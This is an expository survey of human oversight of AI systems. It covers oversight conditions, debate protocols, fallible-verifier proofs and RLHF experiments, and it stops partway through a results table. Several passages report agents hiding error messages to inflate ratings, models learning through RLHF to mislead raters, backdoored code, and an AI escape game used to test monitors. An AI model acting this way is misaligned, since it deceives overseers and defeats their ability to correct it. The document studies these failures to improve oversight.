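# Human oversight of AI systems: what people can check, where they fail, and how interpretability tools help

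## What human oversight is and what it requires

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor what the system does and intervene when they judge it necessary. The person making that judgement is the overseer, who may be a rater, an auditor, a code reviewer or a user of the system. Oversight is one of the main tools of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Nobody can write down those intentions for every situation, so at some point a person has to look at what the system did and decide whether it matched them.

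### Training, audit and use

People judge a model at three points, the first of which is during training. A rater might read two answers to a question about mixing two medicines and mark the better one. Developers collect many such ratings and train the model to produce outputs that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A rater may know too little pharmacology to judge a model's answers about it. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define it as the problem of using limited human oversight effectively to align a model in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The first definition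 concerns scarce human time and the second concerns a lack of human ability, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. The 2026 paper adds that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production.

Before release, auditors examine the finished model. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its faults, might spend two weeks trying to get instructions for a chemical weapon out of a chatbot. If the team succeeds, the developer holds back the release.

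After a model is released, people supervise it in use. For example, a programmer might use an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files. Before the agent deletes a folder, it shows her the command and asks her to approve or reject it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that such requests make the user the overseer, so she has to check the agent's work as well as do her own. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, 2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divides oversight into three stages. Users steer the agent by setting its task and permissions before it starts, watch for serious failures while it runs, and afterwards reconstruct what it did.

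Mitchell and colleagues argue that, for agents, testing before release cannot make supervision in use unnecessary. Developers build agents to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list the possible sequences of actions in advance, and testing long sequences takes far more resources than testing single answers. Supervision in use has its own weakness because it works one case at a time. If the programmer wrongly approves a command, only that command runs, whereas if raters consistently prefer a wrong kind of answer, the model learns to give that kind of answer to everybody.

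### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

People usually call all of these arrangements "human in the loop," which obscures an important practical difference between them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose sorting them by what happens if the person does nothing.

When a person has to approve each action, nothing happens without her. Baum and Laux call this a gate. When a person monitors a system and can stop or override it, her power is a switch, and the system carries on unless she uses it. The two can look almost alike on a screen, and a well-known scale of automation places them only one level apart. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The difference is larger than one level suggests, because when the overseer is away, a level 5 system waits for her while a level 6 system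 goes ahead with every action.

A person can also review behaviour in the aggregate, by reading a day's or a week's logs and using what they find to change the system's settings or have it retrained. By then the logged decisions have already taken effect, but the reviewer can see patterns that no single case reveals, such as a hiring system that rejects one group of applicants slightly too often. Monitoring differs from this kind of review because a monitor can act before an output takes effect, however long the wait. If a company holds a batch of decisions overnight until somebody has read it, Baum and Laux still count the reader as a monitor. Monitoring does not have to cover everything. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar, that overseers may look at every output or only at samples.

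Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone systematically prepared for the role who can consciously monitor the system and intervene to reduce risk substantially. By this definition, a person who must click "approve" on every decision but judges none of them is a gate in the causal sense, but not an overseer. Baum and Laux also hold that oversight is always a switch rather than a gate, because a person whose click the process needs is one of its working parts. That seems too strict for ordinary usage, since an engineer who reads every command with care is surely overseeing something. Baum and Laux can answer that she holds two roles at once. They allow this but see a conflict of interest in it, and they recommend that someone independent also review the overall pattern of decisions. On either reading, an approval button isn't evidence of oversight unless one knows what the person using it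 does.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. They define control as operational measures taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight happens either at the level of policy and governance or after the fact, and it mostly serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. They use "supervision" for the two together.

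Manheim and Homewood's classification does not line up with the three points described above. RLHF counts as control because it constrains the model in advance. The model may still be capable of a harmful output, but the training keeps it from appearing. Red-teaming before release counts as oversight, while having a person approve each action counts as control. Watching a running system is harder to classify. They call it active oversight, although it happens in real time, and treat the intervention that follows as control. They admit that the classification of some cases depends on how one describes them. In their example, a human inspector stands at the end of an automated production line. Management can describe the inspector as overseeing a separate machine, or describe the line and inspector as a single system with a human in the loop.

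Most writers don't make this distinction and use "oversight" for both. But the broader usage hides the fact that oversight needs some form of control to prevent harm. When a red team finds a flaw, for example, this prevents no harm until the developer fixes the flaw or blocks the behaviour. Control depends less on oversight, since engineers can build a rigid limit into a simple, well-understood system and have nobody watch it. Manheim also has a legal purpose for the distinction. The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and in *No, We're Not Getting Meaningful Oversight of AI*, a post about the paper, he hopes that better standards will make it harder for companies to claim oversight where none is occurring or possible.

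### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the purpose of oversight, which is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some action of hers would avert it (causal power), she knows enough to choose that action (epistemic access), she can carry it through (self-control), and she wants to (fitting intentions). They call an overseer effective if and only if she meets all four conditions.

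In a hypothetical case, an AI agent that maintains a company's customer database proposes deleting every account with no login in the past two years, about 40,000 in total. An engineer has to approve the change. She should reject it, because several hundred of those accounts belong to customers who pay by invoice and never log in.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The engineer lacks it if the agent has already run the deletion by the time the request reaches her screen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a request that follows an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". She also lacks it if her rejection cancels this one command but the agent can still delete the same accounts with another command that needs no approval. Sterz and colleagues call such options pseudo-options, and their plainest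 example is a stop button that does not work. An option can be unattractive and still be real, so she has causal power even if rejecting the deletion would delay a product launch by a week. A recent backup would give her some power even after the deletion, because she could restore the accounts.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including the risks, the possible interventions and their likely effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the monitoring side of this into three steps, and the engineer can fail at each. The information may be missing, if the request reads "remove stale accounts" and shows neither the command nor the number of rows. She may not notice it, if the number is buried in four screens of text. Or she may notice it and misread it, because nobody told her about the customers who pay by invoice. A better interface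 would help with the first two problems but not the third, which requires knowledge of the business.

Self-control means that the engineer can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Suppose this is her ninetieth request of the day and the other eighty-nine were harmless. She has the button and the information, but she approves the request without paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as "approval fatigue". Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander. In that case, the design of the job is more at fault than the person's character.

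An overseer has fitting intentions when they mean to reduce risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Malice is the extreme case of unfitting intentions, but ordinary incentives can also undermine good ones, less visibly. The engineer's manager may judge her by whether the clean-up is finished on Friday. Or the company may require a written justification for every rejection but none for an approval. Sterz and colleagues expect such a rule to discourage people from overriding a system even when they think it is wrong.

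Sterz and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, as a threat to an overseer's knowledge, self-control and intentions. They add that it is especially likely with systems that work well, because it is then rational for people to direct their attention elsewhere. If that is right, improving the agent will not by itself improve human oversight of it, because the engineer reviewing its requests will see fewer bad ones but be less ready to catch each one.

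On this account, causal power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. So an engineer who approved a deletion that the agent's summary had misdescribed was not morally responsible for the loss, even though her name is in the log. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which overseers are blamed for failures they had no means to prevent.

The list is useful for diagnosing why oversight failed, because the conditions have different remedies. A company that responds to fatigue with more detailed screens may well make things worse. The list is less useful for predicting failures. Its definitions rely on words like "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues leave vague on purpose because overseers need different things for a factory robot than for a university admissions tool. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and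 don't specify how much is enough. After any failure, people can therefore say that some condition must have been missing, but they learn little from saying so. To find out beforehand whether an overseer knows enough, someone has to test her on cases where the right answer is known.

### Handover, error detection and synergy

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The word "deliberate" excludes a colleague who happens to notice that accounts have vanished. Read strictly, the definition also excludes people who rate a model's outputs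 during training, because it covers only the use of a system. It is therefore narrower than what alignment researchers usually mean by oversight.

People in different roles can share oversight. Besides those who check outputs in real time, Gaube and colleagues describe a systemic layer, where people review behaviour over many cases and can redesign or retrain the system, and a compliance layer, where people enforce rules and contracts. In the database case, the engineer would handle the single request, a platform team might review a month of rejected commands and narrow the agent's permissions, and a compliance officer might check the deletions against record-keeping law.

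Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, the agent crashes halfway through the change and the engineer finishes it by hand. She has to know where things stand, but she at least knows from the crash that something is wrong. In error detection, she has to find the fault herself, in a request that looks like all the others. In synergy, she also has to leave sound work alone, so that her interventions don't add errors. At best, the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity.

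An overseer can make two kinds of mistake. She can accept a wrong or harmful output, which is a missed error, or reject or flag a sound one, which is a false alarm. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. Where she sets that threshold determines which mistake she makes more often. Either rate alone is weak evidence of how well she judges. An engineer who approves every request raises no false alarms, and one who rejects every request misses no errors but makes the agent useless to the company.

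Some simple measures have this problem. For companies with nothing better, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: the share of cases that oversight covers, the share of failures it detects in those cases, and the share of detected failures that are then repaired. Suppose engineers see half of an agent's changes, catch 60 per cent of the bad ones they see and undo 90 per cent of what they catch. Then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27, so roughly a quarter of the bad changes are fixed. This calculation is useful because a high detection rate alone can make oversight look more effective than it is. But it doesn't count false alarms, so an engineer who saw every change and rejected them all would get a perfect score.

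### What an overseer can look at

Mitchell and colleagues hold that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, and much of the work on aids for overseers tries to give them more information. Black-box tools, such as a script that sends a chatbot a thousand variants of one question and sorts the replies, use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools also read or change the model's internals, especially its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally, together with the tools for reading it. Manheim and Homewood count it among the things that make oversight of AI possible, and compare such tools to a car's speedometer, which gives the driver a more accurate reading of speed than her own senses do. All of these tools affect epistemic access, or what an overseer can know about the system,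 but they don't give her the power to reject an output.

Many current models also produce a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. If the developer displays it, an overseer can read it without access to the model's internals. In the database case, it might show her that the agent took "no login" to mean "no longer a customer". But as Mitchell and colleagues note, an agent's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions, so it can mislead her, and an agent can produce the text faster than anyone can read it.

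## Formal results: what a limited judge can verify

An overseer who cannot read everything a model writes may still be able to check it, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A mathematician may take years to find a proof, but a computer program can check it line by line once it is written in a formal language. Someone who could not write a sorting program can still run one on a thousand lists and see whether they come out sorted. In computer science, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

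For other questions the advantage shrinks or disappears. If a model recommends a pension reform, the effects that matter most may take thirty years to appear. If it ranks patients for a scarce transplant, two reviewers who agree on every fact may still disagree about the ranking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) restricts its guarantees to claims with a definite truth value and evidence that a person can check. It excludes contested judgements, creative work and questions about what a program does on every possible input, so code is easy to check only for the inputs that the tests cover.

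The post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the main difficulty is the amount of human time oversight takes. It claims that people could understand almost any single action of an early powerful AI if they spent long enough on it, but that there will be too many actions to do this for each one. For example, a reviewer who needs three hours to be sure about one code change cannot do the same for 500 changes a day. Much of the formal work can be read as an attempt to find out how little human judgement per answer is enough, and under what conditions.

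### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes helping a human judge by having two AI systems debate each other. Each system answers the same question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge then picks a winner. One system wins only if the other loses, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line of argument, not everything relevant to the two places. This is enough if both systems always choose their strongest reply, because a system with a better objection would have used it.

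Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. Their proof concerns an idealised version in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in P. If one system supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can check it, which extends its reach to NP. If a second system can reply, the judge can settle whether there is a statement that survives every possible reply, and each further round adds a layer to that question. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves belongs to this class. The proof is short because, by a textbook theorem, every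 PSPACE problem can be written as such a chain of statements and replies.

A judge can settle a question without working out the answer itself. Suppose a ledger has 1,024 invoices that add up to $512,000, and one system, the claimant, states a total of $512,400. The judge asks the claimant for the totals of the two halves. These have to add up to $512,400, so at least one must be wrong. Say the claimant gives $256,400 for the first half, where the true figure is $256,000. The other system, the critic, points to that half, and the claimant has to give totals for the two halves of that half. Each round halves the number of invoices in dispute, so after ten rounds only one remains. The claimant puts it at $900, but it is actually for $500. The judge has done ten additions and looked at one invoice. A ledger of a million invoices would take twenty rounds. If the claimant's figures are all correct,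 the final invoice will match whichever halves the critic picks.

The judge never sees direct evidence for or against the total, so the verdict depends on the critic choosing a half that contains an error each time. If only one invoice was wrong and the critic chose halves at random, it would reach that invoice on average once in 1,024 debates. The invoice must also be genuine. Irving and colleagues note that debate fails if a system can lie about the evidence it reveals.

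The paper also reports a small experiment in which a computer program judged images of handwritten digits from six pixels. Given random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly. In the debate version, two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge sided with the honest player 88.9 per cent of the time. This fell to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest player did not have to name a digit in advance, which fits the ledger example, where the claimant gets caught because it cannot revise the totals it has given. The players chose their pixels by searching with full access to the judge, so the result describes near-optimal play against a program and gives little idea of how people would judge.

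### When neither debater can find the flaw

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe what can go wrong without this assumption, using an example they credit to Barnes (2020). A claimant asserts that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The critic can run a fast test and be confident that the claim is false. But the claimant divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. The rules require the critic to identify a range for which this is false. To do that, the critic would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do so.

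In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest system can break an easy question into subquestions so hard that neither side can locate the error. The judge then can't distinguish a bad argument from a good one, because in both cases the critic fails to find a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such arguments emerged naturally in Barnes's earlier empirical work.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes one reply, which is to make the claimant write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The honest side then needs only a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. People make only a fixed number of judgements, however long the argument is. To train a model that drafts contracts, for instance, developers could show a rater a few disputed sentences instead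 of the whole contract. After training, no person takes part, and users trust an answer unless the opposing system points out a flaw.

The 2023 paper also explains why one system is not enough. In classical interactive proofs, a weak verifier can check a powerful prover's work by questioning it, but the main theorems fail when correctness depends on human judgements that the verifier can only request one at a time. Competition between two systems overcomes this limit, but only if people could, in principle, check the complete argument. A programming model, for example, would have to document every part of its code well enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance, which the 2025 paper calls "a significant sacrifice".

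Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, avoids writing everything out. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, as before. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If it gets the direction right, its reward is proportional to the estimator's error. Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, for which the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. A prover that cannot find its own flaw therefore gains very little from hiding it.

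An honest prover can win if it can answer every subquestion its argument raises and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, which gives a stability parameter of 4. A 1 per cent doubt about each study then creates at most a 4 per cent doubt about the conclusion. For an argument in which ten steps must all hold, the parameter is 10.

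If only unstable arguments are available, an honest prover can lose while being right. The protocol then produces false alarms, but an honest estimator can still beat incorrect arguments on average, with effort comparable to the prover's. The advantage of honesty also shrinks in deeper debates. If the last round is worth at most 1, then with a stability parameter of 4 and five levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096, which could be a very weak training signal.

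The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper had an error that came from the definition of stability. Three of the authors later found and fixed it. The 2023 authors had written one of their main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, which offers some protection against such mistakes.

### One model and one fallible reviewer

Most users have only one model and their own judgement. Zhang and colleagues analyse this case as an interactive proof in which the verifier can make mistakes. In their example, a model outputs a conference schedule with the claim that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker appearing in two overlapping sessions. She picks one at random, compares the relevant entries with the records, and repeats. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

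The analysis needs two bounds for each check. The first, q, is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. For example, if one of 100 requirements fails and she checks one at random, she misses the failure 99 times in 100, so q is 0.99. The second, c, is the lowest probability that she carries out the check correctly. She therefore does the check correctly and finds the flaw with probability at least c(1 − q). Even if every check she gets wrong passes the false claim, the claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q).

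If a check has q = 0.5 and the reviewer has c = 0.9, a false claim passes one check with probability at most 0.55, and five checks with probability at most 0.55⁵, or about 5 per cent. But the reviewer can also wrongly reject a true claim. Even if the model answers every question adequately, a true claim is guaranteed only a 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, chance of passing all five checks. With c = 0.99, five checks let through at most about 3 per cent of false claims and accept at least 95 per cent of true ones. More checks lower the bound on missed errors but allow more false alarms, and the reviewer's reliability determines whether any number of checks keeps both rates acceptable.

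Repeating checks helps little when each one covers a small part of the claim. With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, a schedule with one conflict can survive twenty random checks 83 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that reducing this to 5 per cent would take more than 300 checks. The organiser could instead check the requirements she suspects, but then the model's answers can steer her away from the conflict. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing random checks with ones she chooses, and counting only the guaranteed share of random checks in the bound.

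Repeating checks also fails when a reviewer persistently misunderstands the procedure. The calculation does not require the checks to be independent, but c must hold in every round, whatever happened before. Suppose nine reviewers in ten carry out every check correctly, while the tenth has misunderstood the procedure and passes everything. Their average success rate is 90 per cent, and putting that into the formula for ten checks with q = 0.5 gives a false claim a 0.25 per cent chance of getting through. If one reviewer, chosen at random, makes all ten checks, the actual chance is about 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not accept a success rate averaged over people or rounds as evidence for c.

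Splitting up the work can still help. In a worked example, a person is assumed to do a full matrix multiplication correctly 93.8 per cent of the time, so the bound on missed errors is 6.2 per cent. Five smaller random checks with the same total effort lower the bound to 3.3 per cent. The result depends on assumptions about how demanding each task is, and a somewhat easier multiplication would also meet the 5 per cent target.

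They also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, without prescribed checks of this kind. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's false initial answers without revision, and 67 per cent of the true ones. On multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32 per cent of the false answers and 25 per cent of the true ones. They suggest that the questioner may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the claims that mattered. If so, an answer may survive questioning without any real check.

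### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the ledger and schedule examples, the judge can look at the decisive record, but raters in RLHF often can't because much of an agent's work happens out of their sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a rater who sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the run by its expected value under that belief.

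Their main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, hypothetically, that a successful installation is worth 10 points to the user and a failed one −5. A rater who sees an error message gives −5. A clean log could mean success or a hidden failure, so a rater who thinks success is 80 per cent likely gives it 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7 points. Hiding the error therefore raises the rating of a failed run from −5 to 7 without helping the user. If three installations in ten fail, an agent that shows its errors gets an average rating of 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × (−5) = 3.4, while an agent that hides them gets 7 every time. Both agents are worth an average of 5.5 points to the user, but training on these ratings would favour the one that hides its errors.

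Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define it by how much raters overestimate the result, so it requires no assumption about the agent's intent. They call the opposite problem overjustification, where an agent gives up some of the result's value to make good work visible. Suppose a long, detailed log would prove that the installation succeeded but take 2 points off the value to the user because of the time spent reading it. The rater would give it 8 and the short, clean log 7, even though the short one would be better for the user.

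They prove that if the same events always look the same to raters, and RLHF settles on behaviour worse than the best available, that behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the result already assumes an unlimited supply. Developers could instead model what raters see and believe, and correct for it, but this works only if they know what their raters believe. In some settings the correction recovers the true value of each run up to a constant, which is enough to train on. In others, some ambiguity remains however many comparisons the raters make.

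### When the overseer is less capable

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system. It measures ability with Elo scores, the rating system from chess. If the overseer scores G and the system scores H, the overseer wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). The overseer has a 50 per cent chance of winning when the scores are equal, and about a 9 per cent chance when the system is 400 points ahead.

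Each language model received two scores in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these scores with the model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a system is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, then levels off when nothing is left to learn. They fitted this pattern to four games and used the results to estimate success when the system being overseen is 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer in general ability.

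| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden opponent through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side from a transcript | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden malfunction in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

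The figure for debate looks best mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The slopes of the fitted lines are more encouraging for debate. On three of four question sets, judges improved with general ability while the debaters' success at misleading them stayed roughly constant. On the fourth, neither changed much. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster than the auditors. More capable models produced working backdoors more often, but these were no harder to detect.

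These percentages already assume the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the overseer and its opponent are evenly matched when their general ability is equal, and each one's skill at the game rises by one point for every point of general ability. A single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Four steps of 100 points succeed 36 per cent of the time each, so the whole chain succeeds less than 2 per cent of the time. A chain helps only in games that favour the overseer at equal general ability.

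As the gap widens further, the estimated success rates generally fall, with debate levelling off near 50 per cent. These estimates are extrapolations from fitted lines, and the players were models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models far surpass. Engels and colleagues also had to prompt the opponents to act against the overseer. The percentages are probably more useful as a demonstration of the method than as forecasts.

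### The people in the models

Irving and colleagues prove that, for each problem in PSPACE, one can choose a suitable judge, but developers can't choose human nature in the same way. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, so a claimant that opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to defeat. Irving and colleagues argue that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the AI systems' own capacity limits what debate can settle, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold.

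Both protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle, a source they can consult whose answers define what is correct. The 2023 paper also covers judgements that vary at random, where repeating the debate and taking the majority can help. Repetition does not correct a consistent mistake. If raters always misread a certain kind of contract clause, the misreading is correct by the protocol's definition, and the honest debater is the one that argues for it.

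Lang and colleagues assume that raters respond to expected value with some random noise. They acknowledge that this assumption is false but consider it optimistic, since real raters are likely to do at least as badly. The games of Engels and colleagues involve no people. Zhang and colleagues allow for human error, but they say nobody has tested whether people can carry out their proposed checks reliably. They cite one discouraging precedent, experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

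## Training experiments: what models learn from human ratings

Lang and colleagues proved that raters who see only part of an agent's work can reward it for hiding errors. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice, or whether raters who see everything do better. To find out, researchers compare a model before and after training on human ratings, using tasks where they know the right answer.

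### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, produced the starting model. The contractors then ranked four to nine model outputs for each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs to compare.

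The researchers next fitted a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r. They chose the scores to predict the raters' choices under the Bradley-Terry model, which works much like the Elo system in chess:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose two answers to a question about mixing medicines score 2.0 and 0.5. The formula uses only the difference, 1.5, and predicts that the rater will choose the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 82 per cent. If she does, the penalty for the prediction is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2. If she chooses the other answer, the penalty is −ln 0.18, or about 1.7, and fitting pulls the two scores closer together. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the scores come to reflect what the raters tended to favour.

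In the last stage, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person rates these answers, so the model is trained on any scores the reward model gets wrong.

A model can also find answers that score well only because they are unlike anything the raters saw. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equal to β × ln(p_new / p_start), where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new and starting models give to the answer. If β is 0.1 and the new model is a million times more likely than the starting model to write a certain answer, the penalty is 0.1 × 13.8, or about 1.4, which nearly cancels a gain of 1.5 in the score. A 200-word answer reaches that ratio if each word becomes only about 7 per cent more likely. The penalty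 limits how far the model drifts but does not affect whether it drifts towards better answers or merely more appealing ones.

### Goals that people recognise but cannot write down

The method was developed for robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is hard to write a formula that rewards only a backflip, but a person can easily see which of two clips looks more like one. The researchers compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. They used 800 comparisons to teach another simulated robot to run on one leg.

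The researchers gave the feedback for these behaviours themselves, but they also tested the method with contractors who didn't know how the algorithm worked. On eight simulated robotics tasks that came with a numerical score, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the score itself. Human feedback was typically a little less efficient than automatic feedback computed from the score. On one task human feedback was better, because the instructions asked people to favour clips where the robot stood upright.

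In the same experiments, an agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of the game Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In Pong, when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and people weren't comparing clips of the new behaviour as it appeared.

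InstructGPT showed that a model could also learn something as loose as "follow the user's instructions" from human comparisons. Contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should stick to the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

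People can teach a model a goal that they recognise but can't define or demonstrate, which is a large part of the case for human oversight in training. But the goal they teach is their own. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns a model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. The contractors agreed with one another only 73 per cent of the time, and they had to guess what the people who wrote the prompts had wanted.

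InstructGPT's success was measured mainly by human preference, which was also what the training optimised. That measure would have gone up even if the model had learned to look right more often without being right more often. Looking right and being right can differ much more for an answer about a long document than for a backflip.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between how people rate a model's outputs and whether those outputs are correct. They chose two tasks with known answers and had people judge outputs from the model before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had produced them.

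The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The rater could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The 35 raters were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Raters in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements.

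For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a general reward model, fitted to users' votes on Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of this specific task. For APPS, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters checked programs. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, and the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

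| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

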